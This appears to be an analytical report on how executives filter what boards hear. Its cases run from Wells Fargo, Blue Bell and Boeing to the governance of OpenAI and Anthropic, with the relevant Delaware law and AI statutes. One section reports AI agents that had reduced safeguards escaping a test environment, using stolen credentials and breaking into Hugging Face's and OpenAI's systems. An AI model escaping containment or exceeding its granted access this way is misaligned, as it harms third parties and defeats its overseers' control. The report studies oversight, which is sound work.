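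The bank's internal investigators had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations in the Community Bank in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014, or 2,522 in all. A revised draft gave the proportion, about 1% of employees. After a lawyer questioned the basis for that figure, someone deleted it during a conference call between the division and the legal team. Everyone on the call who gave an interview claimed not to remember why. The directors concluded from the emails that Claudia Russ Anderson, the division's risk officer, had most likely called the figure unreliable, with Tolstedt's support, although the head of internal investigations had defended it.

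On 19 May the committee heard instead that 230 employees had lost their jobs. That number covered only one investigation, which had started in Southern California and focused on particular tricks, such as changing customers' phone numbers so that the bank could not survey them about their service. The division had identified suspects by looking for people who had done this 50 times in three months. The directors left the meeting believing that the bank had dismissed 200 to 300 people, mostly in Southern California, when the full total was eleven times as high.

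Several executives already knew roughly how high it was. Stumpf, who chaired the board, had known since late 2013 that the Community Bank dismissed about 1,000 people a year for these violations, and he took it as good news that the other 99% behaved. Two days before the risk committee met, he mentioned a figure of about 1% in an email to a colleague. The committee did not have this information, and Stumpf did not attend its meeting.

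The deletion was one episode in several years of filtered reporting, in which people select, summarise or leave out facts as information passes up to the board. From late 2011, Russ Anderson challenged the wording of the security department's reports to the audit committee, and she told the department's head that he made the problem sound "so much worse than it is". She preferred to give one management committee some information orally because regulators would see the slides. Tolstedt told a regional manager to stop talking to the bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin. A risk officer's direct access to the board does little good if the officer can't find out what is happening in the business. Loughlin could take a problem to the board, but he relied on Russ Anderson, who reported to Tolstedt, for his knowledge of the division.

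### What the directors did next

The risk committee harshly criticised the presentation. Management hired consultants to review sales practices and estimate the harm to customers, and the full board spent most of its October 2015 meeting on the subject. Many directors thought Tolstedt was playing the problem down again. In December, Hernandez and the lead independent director told Stumpf over dinner that Tolstedt could no longer lead the division effectively. Yet in February 2016 the directors who set executives' pay accepted Stumpf's argument that she should receive the same treatment as her colleagues. Board members still thought about 230 people had been dismissed.

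In May 2016, a year after the presentation, the bank's ethics officer gave the audit committee correct annual totals. Directors had asked for the ethics office to be more involved. In September the directors learned from a settlement with a federal regulator that about 5,300 employees had lost their jobs since 2011.

Wells Fargo's independent directors maintain that the risk committee had expressly requested the division-wide total in 2015. Their own chronology is less clear, since in it Hernandez asks for the broader context and Stumpf guesses which specific figures the committee would want. Hernandez did challenge the threshold of 50 phone numbers at the meeting, so he could see that the investigation had counted only some offenders. The next question was how many people the bank had dismissed in total, but the directors do not describe anyone asking it in the following months.

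The directors had also received earlier warnings. Papers for the audit committee had mentioned employees "gaming" the sales system since at least 2002, but alongside cases of embezzlement and expense fraud in long quarterly packs, one part of which ran to 50 to 150 pages. From 2005 on, the executive overview mentioned the subject only twice. After the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the practices in December 2013, management listed them among 19 noteworthy risks and rated them high. Tolstedt was due to tell the risk committee in April 2014 whether the sales targets caused bad behaviour, but she was absent on jury duty and, according to the chronology, did not address the committee on the subject until April 2015. The directors concede that they should have insisted on detailed plans with measurable results and pushed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt.

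*Uniquely Flawed* (2020), a report by Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee, was harsher. It concluded that the board had failed to hold management accountable, mainly between 2016 and 2019, when a new chief executive and his team again gave directors incomplete and overly optimistic information and the board kept supporting them despite warnings. Karen Peetz, who chaired the risk committee, resigned in January 2019, partly because her colleagues would not hold management to account. The report is partisan and spends much of its length blaming the other party's regulators, but Peetz described the board from her own experience as a director.

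The directors had reason to blame management in 2017, because shareholders were demanding that the board take legal action over the scandal. Tolstedt declined an interview on her lawyers' advice. But the evidence that the figure was deleted is strong, because it consists of drafts and emails written at the time. It is less certain that the right number would have made the board act sooner, since Stumpf had known it for well over a year and saw no cause for alarm.

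### Silicon Valley Bank and the altered yardstick

Executives can also change what a board sees by changing how they measure a risk. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. In its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the Federal Reserve found that management had not given the full board adequate information about the bank's risks, and that the board had not held management accountable for them.

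The bank had exceeded its own limit on the damage that a change in interest rates could do. In April 2022 it changed an assumption in its model so that deposits appeared likely to stay longer. This lowered the measured risk, although the bank had not sold bonds or bought protection to reduce it. The case resembles theoretical models in which a chief executive designs the test that the board will rely on. A director who saw only the new result would not have known that the method had changed without asking.

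The Federal Reserve was reviewing a failure that its own staff had not prevented, which gave it a motive to stress the bank's faults. But it also criticised its supervisors, who had seen some of the problems and acted too slowly.

### What the law expects directors to find out

Most of the American law on this subject comes from Delaware. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation law is the protection that Gesser and colleagues cited for directors who rely in good faith on officers and experts. Without such a rule, directors would have to check every figure themselves, and few outsiders would take the job. The rule does not protect a director who knows that a report is wrong, and it does not address risks that no report covers.

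Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law, took up that problem in 1996. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million to settle claims over its payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and shareholders argued that the directors should have known. The court held that a board must try in good faith to ensure the company has a reporting system that brings directors important information in time. Strine (2019), then chief justice of Delaware, restated this duty in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Directors breach it if they do not try to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

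The shareholder must show bad faith, not just carelessness, and the Caremark court called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on. Claims usually fail because the board had some system for receiving reports. Strine cites two cases that courts dismissed, one in which managers had deliberately hidden the backdating of share options from the audit committee and another in which General Motors customers had died. The duty requires a board to set up a system for receiving information, but it does not make directors liable whenever managers use that system to mislead them.

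Courts usually decide these cases before any trial. The claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder suing on its behalf must first show that the board cannot be trusted to decide whether to sue, for instance because most directors would probably be liable themselves. The judge works from the complaint and the documents it cites, and draws reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favour. The Blue Bell and Boeing rulings came at this stage, before any witness had testified, so they describe what shareholders alleged, often with company minutes to support it.

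### Blue Bell: good news in the minutes

*Marchand v. Barnhill* concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker whose products infected customers with listeria in 2015. Three people died. Blue Bell recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

Inspectors had found problems at its plants since 2009, including condensation dripping into ice cream cartons. In 2013 the company had five positive tests for listeria, and in 2014 it had ten. The shareholder obtained the board's minutes and compared them with what managers knew:

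| Date | What management knew | What the board's minutes contain |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | An outside laboratory twice reported likely listeria at the Oklahoma plant | Meeting five days after the second report: nothing about listeria |
| April 2014 | More positive listeria tests, and three tests for other bacteria far above legal limits | A brief discussion of two plants and "a good report" from the state environmental regulator |
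| September 2014 | Positive listeria tests had continued during the year | A remark that a recent outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| 13 to 19 February 2015 | Texas health officials had found listeria in Blue Bell samples | Meeting on 19 February: nothing about listeria |
| 23 to 25 February 2015 | The company had begun a limited recall | First discussion of the problem |

The board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety and no rule that managers must pass on test results. It heard about the plants when the chief executive, Paul Kruse, or the head of operations, Greg Bridges, chose to mention them. Bridges gave the board favorable accounts of the environmental report and the sanitation audit. Those accounts may have been accurate, and they gave directors some reason to feel reassured.

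The lower court dismissed the claim. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, an outside laboratory, government inspections and executives who regularly discussed operations with the board. The judge thought the shareholder was complaining that the system had worked badly, not that there was none. The Supreme Court reversed. Strine reasoned that manuals and inspections informed managers, whereas the law required an attempt to inform the board. He called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made essentially one product. He added that if general talk about operations were enough, the duty would mean nothing, because managers raise some operational matter at every board meeting.

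Someone may have mentioned listeria to the directors in a conversation that the minutes do not record. But the board's behaviour once it knew does not suggest that it had been worried about the problem for long. It left the response to management and, a month into the recall, passed a resolution supporting the chief executive and his staff. In February 2016 the directors voted to remove Kruse as chairman, then voted to reinstate him after he threatened to resign.

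### Boeing: what directors heard after the first crash

Shareholders alleged much the same gap at Boeing, which made a far more complicated product. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), a Court of Chancery decision, sets out the allegations in detail. A new airliner, the 737 MAX, had software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated the nose was too high. The sensor was prone to false readings, and most pilots did not know the software existed. The software brought down a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people.

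Before the first crash, none of the Boeing board's five standing committees was assigned to oversee aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general but concentrated on finance and production. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive and board chairman, sent the directors a monthly business summary that contained no safety data. Employees could take safety concerns to an internal review board, but middle managers ran it and it had no link to the directors. In the summer of 2018 a senior engineer at the 737 factory warned the head of the programme about safety problems and admitted being hesitant to put family members on a Boeing plane. Some such complaints reached senior executives, but none reached the board.

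When Boeing's directors approved the 737 MAX in 2011, they discussed engines, schedules and penalty clauses. Three people who were present did not recall anyone asking whether it was safe to fit larger engines to an old design.

Muilenburg first wrote to the directors about the Lion Air crash a week later. In a half-page email, he assured them that the fleet was safe and did not mention the software. Around the same time, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a correction the software would cause a fatal crash every two to three years, and Boeing's own analysis was consistent with that estimate. On 12 November *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the system. A director forwarded a summary of the article to Muilenburg and expected him to brief the board. Muilenburg told the directors that the article was "categorically false"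 and blamed the crew.

On 23 November, 25 days after the crash, the directors met for the first time to discuss it, in a telephone call that Muilenburg had described as optional. His notes for the call explained the software and a planned correction. The agenda for the December board meeting allowed five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February, two weeks before the second crash, the directors decided to put off any investigation of their own until regulators had finished theirs.

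Boeing's directors, unlike Blue Bell's, had a source outside the company, because journalists were reporting the central facts. But the directors took those reports to the chief executive, who had the most reason to deny them, and largely accepted his answers. Information that bypasses the chief executive is of limited use if directors then rely on the chief executive to tell them whether it is true.

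Zurn allowed the claim against the directors to proceed on both Caremark grounds: that the board had set up no system for overseeing aircraft safety, and that it had ignored a clear warning after the first crash. The directors objected in *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that she had ruled early and on a partial record. The parties settled that November, so no trial tested the full record. Under the settlement, Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to maintain a board committee for aerospace safety, have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separate the posts of chair and chief executive.

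### Boeing again: a well-informed board

In January 2024, soon after the reforms, a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair rivets and had not put the bolts back, and nobody had recorded the removal. Shareholders sued the board again, and the court dismissed the case on 13 August 2026 (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

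This time the directors had received a great deal of information. They discussed aircraft safety at every board meeting, and the new safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Managers told them about inexperienced workers, faulty parts from the supplier that built the fuselage, and debris left inside aircraft. Managers also reported that some employees were wrongly certifying work as complete, and admitted in 2023 that their efforts to stop this had not yet produced meaningful improvement. The committee met within a day of the accident.

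The shareholders argued that these reports were dozens of red flags the board had ignored. Zurn saw most of them as ordinary accounts of known risks that management was working to reduce. As she read the law, a red flag must point so plainly to serious wrongdoing or disaster that ignoring it implies bad faith, and it must concern the kind of failure that later occurred. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, partners at the law firm that defended the directors, note that she dismissed the case with prejudice, which bars the same plaintiffs from bringing the claim again.

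Managers had told the directors that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of corrective action. Some of the FAA's actions since 2019 had concerned Boeing's rules on removing parts, the procedure that failed in the factory. But the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what the letters were about, and the court counted this in the directors' favour. On that reasoning, a report that mentions regulators' letters without describing their contents leaves directors less informed and also makes them harder to sue.

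The decision may still be legally correct. Boeing's lawyers argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and a court that punished boards for receiving detailed reports would encourage them to ask for fewer. The decision is more troubling as evidence about oversight. Three years of regular reports to a committee with expertise in aviation and engineering did not prevent the accident. The directors had heard about several of the general weaknesses behind it, but the reports did not single out the missing bolts.

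### Could the duty reach AI?

None of these rulings concerned AI, but they suggest how a shareholder might bring a claim against the directors of an AI developer, starting from *Marchand*. A company that sells little except AI models resembles one that sells only ice cream, and its model evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, resemble Blue Bell's listeria tests. If the board had no regular way to hear the results, the shareholder could argue that the directors had made no attempt to oversee the company's central risk.

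The directors would answer that the duty mainly concerns compliance with the law. Zurn distinguishes legal risk from business risk, which courts leave to the board's judgement. She relies partly on a 2022 decision about SolarWinds, a software company whose customers were hacked through its product. That court knew of no Delaware ruling holding directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk. Unlike selling contaminated food, having a model with dangerous abilities may not in itself be illegal. How strong the duty is at an AI developer would therefore depend on what legislation requires the company to test, report or prevent.

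The duty also protects the company and its shareholders before anyone else. In the first Boeing case, Zurn acknowledged that the primary victims were the dead and their families, but the claim before her was for Boeing's own losses. If an AI system harmed many people and cost its developer little, shareholders would have little to recover.

A 2023 ruling about McDonald's may prove more relevant to filtered reporting. The Court of Chancery held that officers, too, have a duty of oversight, which includes passing serious warnings upwards. An executive who knowingly kept a dangerous test result from the board could breach that duty. Shareholders can find the duty hard to enforce, because the board normally decides whether to sue an officer. In 2021 the shareholders' claim against Boeing's officers failed for that reason, although their claim against the directors went ahead.

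### Why scandals cannot show how common filtering is

Investigators examined these companies because something had gone badly wrong. If executives elsewhere leave bad news out of board papers and no disaster follows, nobody searches the company's documents to find out. These cases therefore show how filtering happens but give almost no indication of how often it happens.

These cases alone can't show whether filtering reports to the board is fairly rare and dangerous or normal and harmless. Suppose, for example, that managers filter reports at 200 of 1,000 companies, and that 5% of those companies have a scandal, compared with 0.5% of the other 800. There will be ten scandals in the first group and four in the second, so investigators will find filtering in 71% of scandals, although it occurs at only 20% of companies. Now suppose instead that managers filter reports at 714 of the companies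 and that this makes no difference, so 1.4% of companies have a scandal either way. Investigators will again find filtering in ten scandals out of 14.

Hindsight also distorts what inquiries find. The lawyers who searched Wells Fargo's files knew which lines in a 150-page report would turn out to matter, unlike the directors who first received it. Some of what looks like concealment in an inquiry may have been an ordinary attempt to keep a report short. To estimate how common filtering is, researchers would have to compare internal documents with board papers at randomly chosen companies, including those where nothing had gone wrong.

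## 2023 to 2026: what the boards of AI developers were told

In 2024 a law firm searched the files of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to find out why its board had dismissed the chief executive. OpenAI released only a summary, whereas Wells Fargo's directors had published a detailed report of a similar search. The best public evidence of what OpenAI's directors knew is therefore the sworn testimony that people on both sides of the dispute gave in May 2026.

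### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the commercial business. The directors' duty was to its mission of developing AI that benefits humanity. Three of the six directors were insiders: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

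On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors removed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Employees threatened to resign, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned five days later. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

The outside directors acted after an insider came to them. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the process began when Sutskever confided his concerns. He then wrote the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had not shown the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make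 the discussions disappear.

Sutskever did what Fama and Jensen had hoped inside directors would do, but he did it privately and, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), only after thinking about his concerns for about a year.

### What the former directors said

Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued the company in 2024. He argued that Altman and Brockman had abandoned its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. His lawyers used the former directors' evidence to portray Altman as a chief executive who avoided oversight.

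The best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that the directors learned of it on Twitter, and that Altman had for years withheld information and sometimes lied to them (Fortune, 2024). She later repeated her claim about the launch under oath (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, supported her, describing "extreme concern" on the board about a release without any communication to it (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness, but she also called Altman a friend.

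Sources differ on the context of Toner's remark that she was "used to the board not being informed about things." The Daily Journal connects it with ChatGPT, while Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, a report of the seventh day of the trial, connects it with the release of GPT-4, a more capable model. According to the same report, Toner learned that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without approval from the Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI and Microsoft had created this body to review potentially risky models before release, and it was not a board of directors.

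OpenAI released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, in November 2023 without a review by the Deployment Safety Board. Toner testified that Altman told the directors it did not need one, and Musk's lawyers maintained that Altman's statement was false. A chief executive might fail to mention a product launch because he thinks it is unimportant. Wrongly telling directors that no review is required would be more serious, because it also removes their reason to ask for the results.

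OpenAI's board was supposed to oversee the commercial business, but it depended on the company's leaders to report what that business was doing. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* quotes McCauley as saying that the directors had little confidence that the information they received let them make informed decisions. She also said that Altman had lied to another director about whether she wanted Toner off the board. If that is true, the misinformation affected the directors' relations with one another as well as their knowledge of the company. Directors who distrust each other are less likely to compare what each has heard.

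Other evidence shows that the directors did receive some sensitive information. Zilis recalled a proposal to buy a large amount of energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Both disclosed their interests and did not vote, so the board knew about the conflict. Zilis still thought the deal strange and speculative, but her complaint was about the executives' judgement.

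Murati may be the most useful witness because her testimony does not fully support either side. She testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive with her and others. Yet she wanted him to stay, and she pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully because she feared the company would collapse. Sutskever also changed his position and signed a letter calling for Altman's reinstatement to try to save the company. Their evidence suggests that executives can believe a chief executive misleads people and still oppose the board's decision to remove him.

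### Altman's answer and the outside review

Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and that he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He acknowledged a breakdown of trust and a large difference of opinion. When asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he said he had heard people say so, but he described himself to the jury as honest and trustworthy.

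Two of the directors who took over after the crisis, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, had offered a more specific defence in *The Economist* in May 2024. They pointed out that OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. On this account, the company's leaders did not see the launch as a major decision, and few people in 2022 expected the chatbot to become so popular. This plausibly explains why nobody told the board. But the executives who judged the launch minor also decided whether to tell the directors about it, so the board had no opportunity to disagree.

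The new board also relied on the outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI announced their main conclusions. The lawyers found that the former board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They attributed the decision to a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also criticised the former directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

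These conclusions are compatible with much of what Toner and McCauley said. Directors may lose trust in a chief executive because they think he withholds information, including information about safety, even if they don't believe any particular product is dangerous. The published summary did not identify which of Toner and McCauley's specific allegations the documents supported. OpenAI never released the full report, so the public, like a director who receives only management's summary, could not check the summary against the underlying evidence. The board that commissioned the report had already kept Altman as chief executive, so it had a reason to want the matter closed.

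Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, testified for the company about the later period. He said that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 employees worked on safety. He could not say what the board had heard in 2022 or 2023, before he joined.

### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026, the nine-member jury found in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

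The verdict did not settle whether Altman misled the board. Musk had accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, but OpenAI won because he sued after the statute of limitations had expired. The jurors therefore did not have to decide who was telling the truth about ChatGPT or GPT-4 Turbo.

Piedmont Exedra reports that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as an expert for Musk about what a nonprofit's board should expect. He said it was unacceptable not to give directors complete and reliable information, and that a board should not tolerate a release without the required safety review even if the model proved safe. Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and was asked to assume that Musk's lawyers could prove their version of events. When Microsoft's lawyer objected that he knew nothing about AI technology, Schizer answered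 that he did not need to know about it to judge a board's responsibilities.

### How safety information reaches OpenAI's directors now

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its four members included Altman (OpenAI, 2024), so the chief executive helped to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, when the company made it independent of management, with Kolter as chair.

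OpenAI then restructured in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a company, OpenAI Group, and the committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can require safety measures and stop the release of a model. Its chair may also attend OpenAI Group's board meetings and see the safety information that those directors receive.

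Suppose OpenAI's tests cannot rule out that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Staff report this to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which might recommend stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees that decision. The committee can require more reports from management, and the board can reverse management's decisions. But to use these powers, directors would need to learn that the advisers and leadership had disagreed.

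The tests leave room for disagreement. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with American and European rules, that it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Some tests can rule out that a model has crossed the threshold but cannot confirm that it has. OpenAI also treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. A director who reads only that a model is "below the threshold" would not learn of these uncertainties.

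Management also controls changes to the framework. Those who may propose changes include the Safety Advisory Group, executives and several heads of department, and the legal department decides which updates are needed. Important changes then go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight". The framework does not list the committee among those who may propose changes, though nothing in it prevents directors from asking for one.

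In September 2024, OpenAI promised that the committee would receive reports on the technical assessment of current and future models and on monitoring after release, and would have regular contact with safety and security staff. The full board would receive periodic briefings. Contact with staff could reveal a concern that the written reports leave out, but only if directors meet employees other than the senior managers who approved the reports, and those employees feel able to raise it.

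In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any major training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The ideal is a safety case, a document setting out the argument and evidence that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, and OpenAI describes matching their rigour in AI as an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safety cases and reviews for a model's move from research to use by staff and then to public release.

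Safety cases could help directors by letting them challenge each step of the argument. For example, if a case concludes that a model is safe to train because it cannot reach the internet, a director could ask who tested that barrier and how. But the company still writes the case and chooses what evidence to include.

Accounts also differ on who at OpenAI assesses catastrophic risks as a whole. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had broken up its team for assessing catastrophic risks at the end of July 2026 and divided the work by subject among other teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. Neither side disputes that different people lead the work on different risks. If so, a director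 who wants to know how the risks combine depends heavily on the head of safety, who receives all the reports.

The committee has more technical knowledge than most. Kolter is an AI safety researcher, and in September 2026 Paul Christiano, who had evaluated advanced models for the US government, joined him on the committee. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

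Outsiders cannot tell how well the arrangement works. OpenAI publishes reports on its models, but not the committee's papers or minutes. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that he could not say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, but outsiders can currently verify very little of what passes between OpenAI's management and its directors.

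### Anthropic's board and its Trust

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, established the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as a second set of overseers above its board, made up of five people with no financial interest in the company. The trustees gained the right to choose a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic must also notify them of certain actions that could significantly change the business.

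The company described the main reporting route in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for developing dangerous models. Under the 2025 version, staff wrote a report on what a model could do. The chief executive and an employee called the responsible scaling officer then decided whether to proceed. Before proceeding, they had to send the board and the Trust their decision, the staff report, and any comments from inside or outside the company.

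This rule let directors compare the decision with the evidence and the objections to it, instead of seeing only a summary. But employees wrote the report, and directors received it after management had decided. The board had to approve changes to the rules, and the policy provided for consulting the Trust on them.

Employees could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the responsible scaling officer, who had to notify the board promptly of any breach that created a material risk of catastrophe. If a complaint concerned the officer, the policy required another route to a director. This avoided a weakness at Wells Fargo, where the division's risk officer worked to soften reports about her own division. But for other complaints, the officer decided whether a breach was serious enough to report to the board.

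In February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy and introduced regular public risk reports. Directors can compare these reports with what they hear in private, as they can with a published earnings forecast. The company's staff write these reports too, and can withhold details that might help an attacker or a competitor.

Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026, made ahead of a planned share sale, adds another form of disclosure. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its board and the main risks to its business, and can face lawsuits over false statements. But it doesn't have to publish what directors read before approving a new model, what they asked, or whether the trustees ever objected. The trustees may be in the weakest position, since they have to judge directors who depend on management for most of what they know.

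### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the agents used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task.

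OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities. It says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure the full risk, and that nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well.

It is not publicly known when OpenAI's directors learned of the break-in, whether they heard before the company announced it, or whether they had been told before the break-in that staff were running such tests with reduced safeguards. Nobody has published a timeline like the one shareholders assembled for Boeing's board after the Lion Air crash.

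OpenAI's published *Frontier Governance Framework* sets no deadline for telling the Safety and Security Committee about an incident. Under the framework, staff assess how serious the incident is, notify the "appropriate internal teams", investigate, and decide whether the law requires a report to the authorities. OpenAI may have a deadline in its internal incident plan, and management may have told the committee within hours.

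The directors gained a source outside management when OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August, which gave them more information than Boeing's directors had from press reports. But METR needed access to OpenAI's systems and staff, and its main technical contact there was an employee whom the company dismissed about a month later.

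In a second episode, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company has described the pause and the new controls, but it is unclear what part, if any, the directors played in the decision.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. They were Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact at the company; Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and on ensuring that advanced models could still be monitored; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

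OpenAI maintains that an investigation found a pattern of misconduct in how the three fired safety researchers handled sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) collects the company's statements, including an internal memo that praised the researchers' work and denied that the company dismisses people for raising concerns. A spokesperson said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers allegedly mishandled or which policies they allegedly broke.

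The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The company told Wang that she had opened an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her access to the account for recruiting, that the IT department had not acted on her request to remove that access, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three deny leaking concerns about a new model to the press, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

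Outsiders cannot judge these accounts without seeing the evidence. A company that holds dangerous information has good reason to enforce strict rules about it, and the three dismissed researchers have reason to present themselves favourably. The dismissals could affect what the board hears even if OpenAI was right about the misconduct. The company has not explained exactly what the researchers did wrong, so their former colleagues may avoid contacts that are permitted.

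Some of those contacts evidently reached the board. The researchers wrote in their letter of 8 October that directors and executives had supported Balesni's work on monitoring and that he had coordinated with them. At least one member of the safety staff therefore had a way to reach directors that did not depend on a written summary. The researchers addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others, and warned that their dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak.

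The directors could have learned of the dismissals from the press by 1 October and of the researchers' account from the letter a week later. It is not public whether management consulted the directors before dismissing the three, or showed them the investigation's findings afterwards. The committee could ask for those findings and would have good reason to, because the dispute concerned people who had helped outsiders investigate the company's most serious known incident.

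The researchers also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and OpenAI said it agreed. Such auditors might give directors information from people whose careers don't depend on management. They would help directors less if they reported only to the executives who invited them in.

### What the law requires directors to hear

Directors of these companies have the general duties that Delaware's courts apply to other boards. Three newer sets of rules deal specifically with advanced AI. They say much more about informing governments than about informing directors:

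| Rule | What must reach directors | What must reach the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff warnings made through an internal channel, at least once a quarter | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | No comparable duty to pass on staff warnings | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
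| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Assurance that the company's risk controls are adequate | Reports on models and serious incidents |

SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to give employees who work on those risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers. Every quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it may withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it of wrongdoing. Of the American rules, this requirement comes closest to addressing filtered reporting directly, because management may not keep a warning from the board by deciding that it is too minor.

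But the rule covers only warnings that an employee submits through the channel. If a test produces an alarming result and nobody files a report, SB 53 does not require the company to show the result to its directors. The rule also allows long delays. Suppose a company discovers an incident on 2 January and an employee reports it internally the same day. The company must tell the state by 17 January, but it could wait until the end of March to pass the employee's report to the board. Management would be foolish to wait that long, but the law would allow it, and the state would then know more than two months before the directors.

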